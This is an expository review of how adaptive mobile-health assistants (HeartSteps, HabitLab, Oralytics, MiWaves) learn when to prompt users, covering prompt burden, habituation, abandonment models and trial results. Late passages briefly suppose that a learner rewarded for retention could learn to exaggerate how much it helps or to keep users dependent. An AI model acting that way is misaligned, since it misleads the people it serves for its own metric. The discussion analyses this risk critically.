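Suppose the algorithm estimates that a suggestion adds 40 steps, with a standard deviation of 20. (HeartSteps uses the logarithm of the step count, but plain steps are easier to follow.) With no later loss of steps, the effect is positive with 98% probability, so the algorithm sends at the maximum rate of 80%. A later loss of 30 steps lowers the rate to 69%, and a loss of 60 lowers it to 16%. With a loss of 80, the probability of a net gain is only 2%, but the algorithm still sends at the minimum rate of 10%.

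The limits exist so that the algorithm keeps learning and researchers can analyse the data afterwards. They also mean that someone who does not benefit from the suggestions still receives at least one every two days on average, if she is always available.

### How well it worked

Liao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 37 simulated users modelled on the V1 participants, each over 90 days. It earned more total reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of them. The average gain was about 30 points over 450 decisions, or roughly 7% more steps per half hour if the researchers used natural logarithms.

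This test favoured the new algorithm in two ways. The simulator calculated rewards from the same dosage variable that the algorithm used to make its decisions, with the same factor of 0.95, so the gain could be smaller if real burden builds up differently. The algorithm also estimated the effect of a suggestion with a method that handles changes in a user's ordinary activity better, so part of the gain may have come from that method rather than from accounting for delayed burden.

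The first eight people in the V2 pilot took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than they had in an initial week without the app. Seven of the eight walked more. But there was no control group, and the comparison covers the whole app, so its planning tools and its novelty may have contributed to the increase.

Two of these eight people show the algorithm's weaknesses more clearly than the average does. One was participant 4, whose step count fell after the first week. The estimated effect of suggestions on this person dropped below zero, but the algorithm kept exploring because the estimate was still uncertain, and it sent suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. Each one added to the burden on someone who was probably not benefiting.

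Participant 7 responded strongly to suggestions at first. The response began to weaken around 10 July, but the probability of sending a suggestion did not start to fall noticeably until 16 July, up to 30 decisions later. The algorithm's estimate of delayed harm was already lowering the probability a little, but not by enough. Liao and colleagues concluded that this estimate had to react faster, and that the algorithm should send less when it has little evidence that suggestions work. Bandit algorithms commonly do the opposite and explore most where uncertainty is greatest.

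### A year of messages

*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes HeartSteps II, a year-long deployment among overweight, sedentary adults that is separate from the V2 trial. The protocol gives the planned sample as 96 people in one passage and at least 60 in another. A reinforcement-learning algorithm decides five times a day whether to send a walking suggestion. Participants also receive morning surveys, weekly reviews and messages that interrupt long periods of sitting.

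De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, fitted separate models to ten of the participants, nine of them women. All ten viewed more pages in the app on days with more messages. The direct link between messages and walking was slightly negative in the results, although the researchers describe it in their discussion as no direct effect. Five of the ten walked more on days when they viewed more pages, so messages may have helped some people indirectly.

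The negative link is weak evidence of burden. The app sends its anti-sitting messages only when the tracker has recorded fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, so a day spent sitting produces more messages. Inactivity may have caused the messages, rather than the reverse.

The reported effect sizes are also hard to believe. In the analysis, one extra page view corresponds to at least 6.7 more steps for every minute the tracker is worn. Over a ten-hour day, that would add about 4,000 steps for people who averaged about 6,200 a day at the start.

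This analysis could not have detected habituation either, because the models assumed that the effect of a message stayed the same all year. De La Torre and colleagues also selected people with relatively complete data, who were probably more engaged than the rest. Still, the page views suggest that an assistant rewarded for app use would learn to send everyone more messages, whether or not anyone walked further.

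Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, report that the next version of HeartSteps, V3, will base its reward on how people feel about physical activity instead of on step counts. Their reason is recent evidence that these feelings are more closely tied to keeping up a habit than short bursts of activity are. Under this reward, a suggestion that produces a walk but makes walking feel like a chore would no longer count as a success.

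Gazi and colleagues also explain why an estimate of the harm from repeated prompts in one trial may not hold in the next. V1 took place in Michigan and V2 in Seattle, with a different tracker and participants in different health. V1 had not measured app use, which V2 used to make decisions. They advise designers who build simulators from past trials to keep disengaged participants in the data. A simulator based only on people who stayed engaged would make frequent prompting look safer than it is.

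### Guessing the cost or learning it

A designer can give a bandit a fixed penalty for every prompt, or use a full sequential model that learns how each prompt changes what happens later. Mandyam and colleagues used a penalty, which stopped the assistant after seven prompts in the walker's example. A fixed penalty requires almost no data, but someone has to guess its size.

In the simulations by Lei and colleagues, no single penalty for a suggestion's delayed harm suits both the tolerant and the sensitive user. A suggestion gains 0.2 in average conditions, and its true delayed harm is 0.13 for the tolerant user and 0.53 for the sensitive one. If the designer guesses the midpoint, 0.33, and applies it to both, the tolerant user misses suggestions that would have helped her. The sensitive user is better protected, but she still gets suggestions in good weather, when the immediate gain is above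 0.33 but below the true harm of 0.53.

A full sequential model could in principle learn each user's cost, but the shortage of data that Mandyam and colleagues point out makes this difficult. A year of HeartSteps II provides 1,825 decisions per person, or five a day. Karine and colleagues trained one of their learners, a deep Q-network, for 1,000 episodes of up to 50 decisions each, which could take 27 years at that rate. They trained another, a policy gradient method called REINFORCE, for 15,000 episodes, which could take about 400 years. They deliberately set no limit on data because they wanted to know how well such methods could do at best.

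Nobody can observe habituation or disengagement directly. When Karine and colleagues hid both from the deep Q-network, its reward fell from about 3,000 steps per episode to 1,500, even with a perfect stress detector. REINFORCE's reward fell only slightly, but it needed 15 times as many episodes.

HeartSteps V2 is a compromise between the two approaches. It learns the immediate effect as a bandit does and uses a sequential model only for dosage. It starts with an estimate of the downside of repeated prompts from V1 data, then blends in an estimate from the user's own data. How fast it should do this is unclear, because in three rounds of tuning on different subsets of V1 participants, the best weight for the new estimate was 0.5, 0.75 and 0.1.

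The selected discount factor was 0.9 in all three rounds. At that value, a step taken two days after a suggestion counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a step taken a week later counts for less than 3% as much. A higher factor would have made the estimates noisier and the learning slower. But resentment that takes a month to build up hardly affects this calculation, so the algorithm could still send too many suggestions for the same reason as a plain bandit, only more slowly.

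Another way to reduce the need for data is to start with equations for how a person responds and fit only the equations' constants. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, designed a study that takes this approach, with 48 inactive adults over 270 days. With a fitted model, an assistant could simulate the next few days before sending a notification and predict whether habituation or annoyance would cancel the benefit. To fit the equations, the study varied whether notifications arrived when people seemed to need them, had time to walk and were likely to be receptive. Some participants therefore received prompts at moments the researchers expected to be poor, which is itself a burden.

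The study also used a rule of thumb that counted people as receptive only if they had received fewer than six messages in the past 72 hours and had walked after earlier ones. A cap like this needs no training data, and the walker can understand and change it herself.

For a single new user, the most defensible start is a cap she has agreed to and a dosage penalty set on the high side. If the penalty is too high, she misses some useful reminders, which the assistant can correct later, but if it is too low, she may have stopped reading them by the time the data show it. To learn the right penalty for her, the assistant has to vary how many reminders she gets per week, because varying single reminders reveals mainly their immediate effect. It could randomly order busier and quieter weeks, within her cap, and compare her total steps. If reminders work better after a quiet week, she had habituated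 to them. If she also walks more at times when the app sends nothing, the reminders had become a burden.

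## Users who leave because the assistant experiments

An assistant that has sent too many prompts this week can send fewer next week, but only if the user hasn't uninstalled it. Exploration makes users more likely to leave because some trials are bound to be unwelcome, and the assistant runs most of them early, when the user has seen little benefit. Several mathematical models show how a learner should act when a user can quit. Field data from HabitLab, a browser extension for reducing distraction, show how many people quit when an assistant keeps changing what it does.

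### Why gradual probing doesn't pay

Suppose the walker will accept a certain number of prompts a day and will delete the app if she gets more, but the assistant doesn't know her limit. In *Learning with Abandonment*, Schmit and Johari (2018) proved that, under some simple assumptions, it is a mistake to start with one prompt a day and add another each week for as long as she stays, even though this seems careful.

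In one model, each user has a hidden tolerance θ that never changes. The assistant knows the distribution of tolerance across users, but not this user's θ. At each step t it chooses an intensity x. If x is no higher than θ, the assistant earns a reward r(x) and the user stays; otherwise the user leaves for good. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

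Lowering the intensity never helps here, because a user who has accepted a level once will accept it again. That leaves plans that hold the intensity steady or raise it. Under such a plan, the user accepts step t only if her tolerance is at least x_t, the highest intensity so far. Before discounting, the expected reward at that step is therefore:

r(x_t) × (1 − F(x_t))

F(x) is the share of users whose tolerance is below x. The expression depends only on the current intensity x, not on earlier steps, so the same x is best at every step. The best plan is to choose that value on the first day and keep it.

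If tolerance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward equals the intensity, the expression becomes x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5. If 1 stands for ten prompts a day, the assistant should send five a day from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns 2.5 points per user in total. Climbing from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and then staying there earns 2.22. The assistant still loses the same users, only a little later, and the reward from them before they leave doesn't make up for the lower reward from everyone else during the climb.

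Probing for a user's limit fails because, until the user leaves, the assistant learns only that it hasn't crossed that limit. It finds the exact limit by crossing it, and by then the user has left and the knowledge is useless. This holds for any discount factor, so an assistant that gives future rewards more weight has no more reason to probe.

At the optimal intensity of 0.5, half the users leave at the first step. That may be acceptable for a newsletter, one of Schmit and Johari's examples, because the readers who stay make up for those who unsubscribe. It is less acceptable for an assistant that encourages walking. The model counts a departure only as missed future reward. If each departure also subtracted 2 points, the best intensity would fall to 0.4. The model also assumes that more is better up to the user's limit, but repeated prompts lose their effect well before that. The argument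 against probing therefore applies to such an assistant better than the value 0.5 does.

### A limit that changes from day to day

The walker may accept five prompts on a quiet Sunday and delete the app after three on a bad Monday. At the other extreme from a fixed limit, Schmit and Johari draw a new tolerance at every step, independent of the last. Yesterday's acceptance then says nothing about today, and each step carries the full risk again. The best intensity is still constant, but now it maximises:

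r(x) × (1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ × (1 − F(x)))

In the same example with a discount factor of 0.9, the best intensity falls from 0.5 to about 0.24, or two to three prompts a day. A user would then accept about three steps on average before leaving, compared with one at 0.5. The discount factor matters in this version because a higher one gives more weight to the future rewards lost when a user leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best intensity is only 0.09.

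Most people probably have a usual limit that varies somewhat from day to day. Schmit and Johari show that a constant intensity is close to optimal if this variation is either small or large compared with the differences between people. Between these extremes, the best plan generally raises the intensity over time, but nobody has a practical way to calculate that plan.

A designer who doesn't know whether limits are fixed or change daily could compare the two possible mistakes. Using an intensity of 0.24 when limits are fixed gives up 27% of the reward but keeps 76% of users instead of half. Using 0.5 when limits change daily gives up 21% of the reward, and half the remaining users leave at every step. The lost reward is similar, so the lower intensity is the better guess for an assistant meant to serve the people who install it.

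The assistant also has to learn how tolerance varies across users. Schmit and Johari simulated 2,000 users who arrived one after another and compared three learners. Two were standard bandit algorithms that gave each user a constant intensity and adjusted it for the next, and their regret averaged 90 and 61 points. The third found the exact tolerance of 110 users by raising the intensity until each one left, then used a single fixed intensity for the other 1,890. Its regret was only 37, but this approach would be hard to justify to the 110 users it drove away for the benefit of the rest.

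### Warnings short of quitting

People often complain before they leave. The walker might mute notifications for a day or tap a button to ask for fewer. In a second version of the model, a user who gets too much leaves with probability 1 − q. With probability q she stays, and the assistant receives no reward for that step but learns that it exceeded her limit.

Probing is now useful because the assistant can learn from the user's responses. It searches for the user's limit, roughly by raising the intensity after each acceptance and lowering it after each warning. Eventually it stops searching and keeps to a level known to be safe. Schmit and Johari call this partial learning because the assistant never finds the exact limit.

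The stopping point in the uniform example follows from a short calculation. Say the assistant knows that the user accepts intensity l and that her limit is somewhere between l and u. A slight increase brings a little more reward at every future step if she accepts it. If she doesn't, the assistant loses one step's reward when she warns it, and all future reward when she leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the increase is worth trying only if:

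u − l > l × (1 − 0.9q)

For a user who has never complained, u is still 1, and the rule gives the highest intensity the assistant should try.

| Chance of a warning instead of a departure (q) | Stop raising at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.91 |

The first row is the original model. In the last row the user never leaves, but the assistant still stops below the maximum because it has little left to gain and loses a step's reward each time it oversteps.

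Warnings also affect the best starting intensity. If users nearly always give a warning before leaving, the assistant should start above the constant optimum of 0.5, since a user who finds it too much will probably say so. If warnings are rare and the assistant gives future rewards a high weight, it should start below 0.5. Designers can also influence q, the probability of a warning. A "fewer of these" button on every prompt gives annoyed users an alternative to uninstalling.

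Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021), in *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, give each user a patience budget, so she leaves only after several oversteps. If she accepts a level of 0.3 and objects to 0.6, the assistant knows her limit is in between but has used one unit of her patience. Under their algorithms, how long a user waits for a level that suits her depends on her patience, not on the number of other users. Some oversteps may draw no visible complaint, which is realistic because many people just ignore a prompt they dislike. The budget never refills, though, and the assistant can't see how much remains. An assistant built this way should remember what each complaint reveals about the user's limit and avoid testing the same limit again.

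### When to risk a trial, and with what

Besides how much to send, the assistant chooses what to send and when to try something new. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2024) models users whose chance of leaving depends on whether they liked the current suggestion and the one before it. Leaving is temporary in this model, as when someone closes a video app and comes back the next day.

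In one example, a user leaves after two disliked suggestions in a row and never otherwise. Suppose she likes the best option 90% of the time and an alternative 80% of the time. If the assistant tries the alternative once, right after a suggestion she liked, she gets one fewer liked suggestion on average before she leaves. If it tries the alternative right after one she disliked, she gets ten fewer on average, because a second dislike in a row ends the visit.

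Yang and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that, after a success, adds a bonus to its estimates for rarely tried options, which makes it explore. After a failure it subtracts the same amount, which sends it back to options with a good record. Total regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, and in simulations the algorithm had lower regret than standard bandits that don't account for the user's mood.

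The advice can reverse. If one bad suggestion already makes a user likely to leave whatever comes next, a second adds little risk, and disappointing a user who is still content does more harm. Yang and colleagues give a condition that distinguishes the cases, but checking it requires estimates of how likely people are to leave after each combination of good and bad suggestions. When departures are permanent, an assistant would have to get those estimates from users it has already lost.

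*Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement* (Bastani, Harsha and colleagues) studies a shop that learns a new customer's taste by recommending products. Each time a recommendation falls below a customer's tolerance, she stops paying attention with probability p. No method can keep every customer, because the first recommendations are partly guesses. Standard bandit algorithms can lose all of them, because they keep exploring for as long as they run. If p is 10%, only about 12% of customers are left after 20 unacceptable recommendations.

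The proof uses a set of products constructed so that the shop can't learn a customer's taste without showing her some she finds unacceptable. This may be less of a problem with real catalogues. Turning exploration off is not a reliable protection, because a greedy learner, which never explores on purpose, also fails under this construction. Random variation in the early feedback leads it to switch between products anyway.

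Bastani and colleagues propose narrowing the choice of products before learning starts. The shop uses data on existing customers to pick a set of products that most people would tolerate, then runs an ordinary bandit within that set. Most customers stay and the shop learns what they like, but a customer with unusual tastes may never see the product she would have liked best, and she may leave. Similarly, a walking assistant that offered only short walks and gentle reminders would serve most new users well but would bore a user who wanted to train for a race.

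Bastani and colleagues analysed emails from an airline to 130,510 members of its loyalty programme and found evidence that people do disengage. They used five campaigns to estimate which destinations appealed to whom. Customers were more likely to click in the seventh campaign if the sixth had suited them, even after allowing for how well the seventh suited them. The effect of the earlier email was three times as large as that of the current one (0.06 against 0.02 on the same scale), which is surprising if clicks depend mainly on whether the current offer appeals. Part of the earlier email's effect may reflect a general habit of clicking. The researchers call the results suggestive because the data are observational.

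Maximising an average can also mean abandoning some users on purpose. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, in which a single disliked item ends the session. The table shows how often each type likes each category, and how many items a user likes on average before leaving if the system recommends only that category.

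| Category | First type likes it | Second type likes it | First type's total | Second type's total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 19 | 0.11 | 9.55 |
| B | 79% | 81% | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.01 |

Recommending A to everyone is optimal on average, although nine in ten users of the second type leave after one item. B gives both types a reasonable experience but scores less than half as much. Keinan and Ben-Porat also prove that, in a broad class of cases, the best plan stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations. The older result that a learner must try every action infinitely often applies to a gambler playing a slot machine, which, unlike a user, cannot leave.

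None of these models has been fitted to people who install an assistant to change their own behaviour. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) studies recommender systems more empirically, looking for the point at which more novelty stops being useful to users, even before the usual performance measures fall. For behaviour change, the most direct evidence comes from HabitLab.

### What happened when HabitLab kept changing

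*Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) reports three field experiments on people who had just installed the HabitLab extension. HabitLab normally uses a bandit algorithm to find the interventions that work best for each user. The researchers switched it off and picked interventions at random to isolate the effect of changing interventions.

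The first experiment had 217 participants. In the fixed condition, a user saw the same randomly chosen intervention on every visit to a site. In the rotating condition, the user saw an intervention chosen at random on each visit from those that were switched on, so they might see a timer on one visit and a hidden news feed on the next. Every participant alternated between the two conditions in blocks of one, three, five or seven days.

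Rotating interventions cut the typical time on a site by 34%, from 146 to 96 seconds a day. Habituation is one likely reason, since in the fixed condition time on site rose by about 25% for each day a user had already seen the same intervention.

Rotation also led users to abandon the extension. Kovacs and colleagues measured attrition as the share of users whose browsers had stopped sending data for more than two days and never resumed. They compared users only during their first block, before anyone had switched conditions.

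| | Fixed intervention | Rotating interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Still using HabitLab after 2 days | 78% | 71% |
| Still using HabitLab after 7 days | 68% | 39% |

At any given time, users were about 1.7 times as likely to leave with rotating interventions as with a fixed one. The risk seems to have been highest just after the first change. On the first day after a switch from fixed to rotating interventions, 36% of users left, compared with 14% on days when they stayed with a fixed one. A switch from rotating to fixed was not followed by a similar increase. These daily rates are useful only for comparison, since losing 14% a day would leave about 35% of users after a week, not the observed 68%.

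The second experiment lasted ten weeks and tested whether the number of interventions matters. For each site, new users started with one intervention switched on, half of the default set, or all of it. Most (78%) changed these settings, so Kovacs and colleagues analysed only the 91 who did not. With the full set, the risk of leaving was about twice as high as with a single intervention. With half the set it was about 1.5 times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant.

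This fits the idea that more users leave when there is more variety, though the evidence is thin. The estimate for the full set is compatible with anything from almost no increase in risk to a fourfold increase, and it covers only people who accepted whatever HabitLab gave them. Users who chose six interventions themselves may not mind seeing all six.

### Why people left

Users who uninstalled HabitLab could fill in a short form, and 751 of them ticked at least one reason. The most common was that the interventions were annoying (36%), followed by the feeling that HabitLab wasn't effective (33%). Others said it slowed down their browser (13%) or had privacy concerns (10%). Very few of these people had taken part in the first two experiments, so their answers describe why people left HabitLab in general and can't show why rotation in particular drove people away.

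The two main reasons for leaving, that the assistant was annoying and that it was too weak, call for opposite changes. Making it gentler in response to annoyance wouldn't help users who found it too weak. Comments on the form show the same split. One user wrote that interventions were "not forceful enough", and another objected to seeing them "on every page change or load". The assistant can't tell from a departure alone whether it was too annoying or too weak.

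Other comments came from people who had misunderstood what they were installing. Some had wanted a simple time tracker, and one removed the extension after two minutes because it wasn't what they had expected. HabitLab's website, store page and consent form all explained that interventions would vary. Kovacs and colleagues suspected that people had clicked through the set-up without taking this in, then mistook an unfamiliar intervention for a fault. Alternatively, people may have understood the rotation but felt they had no control over it.

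### Explaining the trial and offering a way out

The third experiment tested remedies for both problems on 93 new users, all of whom received rotating interventions. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a notice each time a new intervention appeared, giving the intervention's name and a reminder that HabitLab shows different ones. A third group saw the same notice with a switch that permanently turned off the new intervention.

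| What users saw with each new intervention | Still using HabitLab after 7 days | Risk of leaving compared with no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 44% | 1 |
| A notice | 79% | 0.36 |
| A notice and an off switch | 80% | 0.42 |

The notice cut attrition from 56% to 21%. Adding an off switch to the notice gave almost the same result, but the reduction in the risk of leaving was not statistically significant in that group. Because the results were so similar and each group had only about 30 people, the difference in significance isn't evidence that explanation worked and control failed. The experiment couldn't show whether the switch added anything to the notice, and it didn't include a switch without an explanation.

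Kovacs and colleagues found no loss of effectiveness in either group, though with so few people they could have missed a moderate one. If the notice does no harm, it is a very easy remedy. It also helps with consent, because many of these users apparently didn't know what was happening when the first change came, even though they had agreed to varied interventions at installation. A walking assistant could do the same with one line under a new suggestion, such as "I'm trying this for the first time. You can turn it off here."

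Even if an off switch doesn't keep more people, it also helps the assistant learn which intervention a user objects to. If she uninstalls instead, the assistant doesn't find out what she disliked and gets no more feedback from her. In the terms of the abandonment models, the switch lets some users who would have left give a warning instead.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest other measures that they did not test. A bandit could introduce new interventions more slowly, or estimate how likely each one is to make a user leave and avoid the risky ones when necessary. The assistant could also announce when the next change will come, or let the user choose among new interventions. Slower exploration looks the most promising of these, given how many people left on the first day of rotation. It is compatible with the result that gradual increases in intensity don't help, because in Schmit and Johari's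 model a user minds how much she gets, and a slow climb ends at the same level. If she minds surprise instead, slower exploration can reduce the number of surprises she meets before she gets used to the changes.

### How far to trust the gain

Two separate experiments found that rotation leads more users to leave. The evidence that it saves time is weaker. It comes from 370 daily records of time on a site, fewer than two per participant, and the margin of error runs from a 4% reduction to a 55% one. Kovacs and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for this result, but their test statistic of 4.88 on one degree of freedom corresponds to about 0.03. Their results table marks the effect as significant only at the 0.05 level, so the reported p-value is probably a mistake. The result is still significant by the usual standard, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

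The seven-day retention figures also rest on fewer people than the total of 217 suggests. Only those whose first block lasted seven days could show what happens over a full week in one condition. Block length was randomly assigned from four options, so this group should be roughly a quarter of the total.

Selective attrition, which Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge, is a more serious problem. Rotation may have driven out the people on whom the interventions had no effect. Imagine 100 users, half of whom spend 60 seconds a day on a site and half 240, whatever the extension does. The average is 150 seconds. If rotation makes 30 of the heavy users uninstall, the average among those who remain drops to 111 seconds, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The researchers alternated the conditions to guard against this by comparing each person with themselves, but that works only for people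 who stay long enough to provide data on both conditions.

The experiments also differ from a learning assistant in that they rotated interventions at random, while a bandit tries many at first and then settles on a few. They most resemble a bandit's early phase, when it explores most and new users are least committed, so the attrition figures may apply to the weeks that decide whether the assistant gets to learn anything. HabitLab's default set contained only interventions that had caused little attrition in pilot tests, so a learner that tried all 27 of HabitLab's interventions might lose people faster.

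### Keeping users and helping them

Rotation shortened visits and lost users, so its overall value depends on how those two effects combine. One way to combine them is to count everyone who installed the extension and assume that people who leave go back to their old habits. On the seventh day, a fixed intervention holds 68% of users at 146 seconds, and rotation holds 39% at 96. If people would spend 200 seconds a day without any help, the saving per person who installed HabitLab is:

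fixed: 0.68 × (200 − 146) = 37 seconds

rotating: 0.39 × (200 − 96) = 41 seconds

Rotation saves slightly more time. If people would otherwise spend 250 seconds, it saves less, at 60 seconds against 71. The two strategies are equal at about 213 seconds. The first experiment had no group without interventions, so it's unknown whether its participants would otherwise have spent more or less than that. If 79% of users stayed when shown the notice and the effect held, rotation would save more in either case. These calculations mix results from different groups of users and ignore selective attrition, so they illustrate how to do the accounting but don't establish which strategy is better.

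An assistant that measured only retention, or only the steps of users who stay, could choose the worse intervention. Suppose a gentle reminder adds 200 steps a day and 90% of users keep the app, while a demanding programme adds 1,000 steps and 60% keep it. Per person who installed the app, the reminder adds 180 steps and the programme adds 600, but a learner rewarded only for retention would choose the reminder. If only 10% stayed with the programme, it would add 100 steps per installation, fewer than the reminder, but a learner that measured steps only among remaining users would still choose it.

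HabitLab's data show that retention can be a misleading measure of effectiveness. The Facebook interventions with the lowest attrition passively showed users how much time they had spent, and Kovacs and colleagues report that these were among the least effective. In a later HabitLab study, they found that easy interventions, which include the timers, shortened the median Facebook visit by only 14 seconds, compared with 64 seconds for hard ones. Users who drifted to having no intervention but kept the extension would count as successes for an assistant rewarded for retention, even though it no longer did anything for them.

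The 2018 paper also raises the question of whether HabitLab should tell people that it is helping them more than it really is, since this might persuade them to stay and eventually reach their goals. A learner rewarded for retention could learn to exaggerate in this way without anyone deciding that it should, because encouraging messages keep people using the tool. Some users who stayed for that reason would have been better off with a stricter tool or none.

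Some users leave because they don't need the assistant, and these departures are not failures. One person uninstalled HabitLab with the comment that it "made me realize I don't have Facebook addiction". A walker who has made her lunchtime walk a habit may delete the app because she no longer needs it. If the assistant treats her leaving as a loss, it has an incentive to keep her dependent on its prompts. It could ask departing users whether they are leaving because they have reached their goal, but few would probably answer, since only eight participants in HabitLab's first experiment filled in the exit form.

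## Ways to learn that cost the user less

Introducing new interventions slowly spares the walker some surprises, but every attempt still burdens her. An assistant can reduce that burden by limiting how often it tries each intervention, learning from other people's responses, practising on simulated users, reusing old records, or asking her a question. Researchers have combined several of these methods in two trials: Oralytics, which prompted dental patients to brush their teeth, and MiWaves, which aimed to help young adults use less cannabis.

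### A floor and a ceiling on every probability

As a learning algorithm's estimates become more certain, it tends towards always or never sending a prompt. Either extreme leaves it without data for comparison, so it can't detect when a prompt stops working or starts to help. Bounded randomisation prevents this by keeping the probability of each intervention between a floor and a ceiling, which HeartSteps set at 10% and 80%.

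A low floor on the probability of sending a prompt means fewer prompts for the user but slower measurement. If the assistant sends a prompt with probability p, it needs a number of decisions proportional to 1 / (p × (1 − p)) to measure the prompt's effect to a given precision. If 100 decisions are enough at 50%, the assistant needs 156 at 20%, 278 at 10% and about 1,280 at 2%. A floor of 20% therefore loses little precision, but a floor of 2% makes a single user's data almost useless for measuring the effect.

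MiWaves used an algorithm called reBandit, with limits of 20% and 80%. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, also replaced the sharp switch in ordinary Thompson sampling, which counts a message as either better or worse than silence, with a smooth curve:

probability of sending = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5 × e^(−21.053·x))

The algorithm uses a smooth curve to convert the estimated gain from sending a message, instead of staying silent, into a probability of sending one. Gains are measured on a scale where engagement with the app earns 0 to 3 points. The algorithm averages the probability over all the gains that are plausible given its data. If the only plausible gain is zero, it sends a message 30% of the time. If the only plausible gain is 0.2 points, it sends one 76% of the time. If large gains and large losses seem equally likely, the average is about 50%. Ghosh and colleagues chose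 a smooth curve because a sharp switch can produce very different probabilities when researchers repeat the same study.

These limits apply to single decisions, so they don't prevent a burst of prompts. At a probability of 80%, five decisions in a row all produce a prompt 33% of the time. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MiWaves team also checked automatically whether anyone had received an unreasonable number of messages over seven days. Neither trial's team found a breach of its limits on probabilities or numbers. But a weekly check can find an excess only after the user has received the messages.

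Other software can also undo what the algorithm decides. Early in Oralytics, the central server didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule, so some participants received a blank one and got no prompts. In MiWaves, an error in the list of active participants gave one person an intervention decision meant for another. When a decision failed, MiWaves was designed to send a message with 50% probability, regardless of what the algorithm had learned. For a user whose probability had fallen to 20%, this would mean two and a half times as many messages for as long as the failure lasted.

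Setting a minimum probability for sending each suggestion is acceptable only if the worst likely result is mild. An unnecessary reminder to walk meets that condition, but a suggestion that someone with a bad knee run up stairs does not. The designer should remove that suggestion from the options for that user, because the assistant would eventually send it if the minimum were above zero.

### Oralytics

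Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. A storage error made the data from seven unusable, which left 72 for analysis. Each participant used an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. An algorithm decided whether to send a prompt twice a day, an hour before the participant usually brushed.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain the reward they designed before the trial:

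reward = brushing quality − cost of the message

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Silence costs nothing. A message costs:

- 100 points if the user has brushed well over the past week (more than 111 seconds per session on average) and has received a message at more than about half of the decisions;
- a further 100 points if the user has received one at more than about 80% of the decisions, however well they brush.

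Both averages give more weight to recent sessions. Someone who averages more than 111 seconds can improve by at most 69 seconds before reaching the maximum, so a penalty of 100 is larger than any average gain a message could bring. For good brushers, the penalty therefore works almost like a cap. The researchers planned to reconsider the figure of 100 as they collected more data.

The deployed system described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a form of Thompson sampling with a linear model of how much a prompt would help. The model's inputs were the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated the model with all participants' data. A linear model can't reproduce the sudden jumps in the cost, so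 it could learn only a gradual decline in the value of prompting.

To find out whether the algorithm had really learned anything, the researchers looked at 16 kinds of situation. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that made no difference in that situation, then compared the results with the real trial. They highlight three cases:

| Time | Recent brushing | Share of decisions with a prompt | Opened the app the day before | Result |
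|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompting is worthwhile |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompting is not worthwhile |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Apparent benefit is probably chance |

In the last case, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose over the course of the trial, which looked like learning. But much the same pattern appeared in simulated trials where the prompts had no effect. Without this check, the team could easily have carried a spurious rule into the next version. For engaged morning brushers, the prompts may have had too little benefit to outweigh the penalty for messaging in the algorithm's reward, rather than making anyone brush worse.

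These results concern what the algorithm learned. Trella and colleagues left the effect on brushing to a separate analysis planned in advance. Because the algorithm randomised every prompt, researchers can tell from the data how a prompt affects the next brushing session, but not whether people brush better with the app than without it, since every participant had the app.

In a larger, controlled trial, 230 people will record their brushing with the toothbrush and app, but only one group will receive coaching, according to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. The listed dates are January 2026 to September 2027. The main measure is the change in brushing over 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. This can show whether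 the coaching as a whole works. To find out how much the learning contributes, researchers would also need a group that received the same messages on a fixed or random schedule.

### Sharing the cost between users

Oralytics made only 140 decisions per person, and brushing varies a lot from one session to the next. The algorithm therefore used full pooling, which updates a single model with everyone's data. The trial recruited about five people every two weeks, so the first participants got prompts based on little data and later ones got better-informed prompts. Pooling reduces the total amount of experimentation, but the earliest users undergo a disproportionate share of it.

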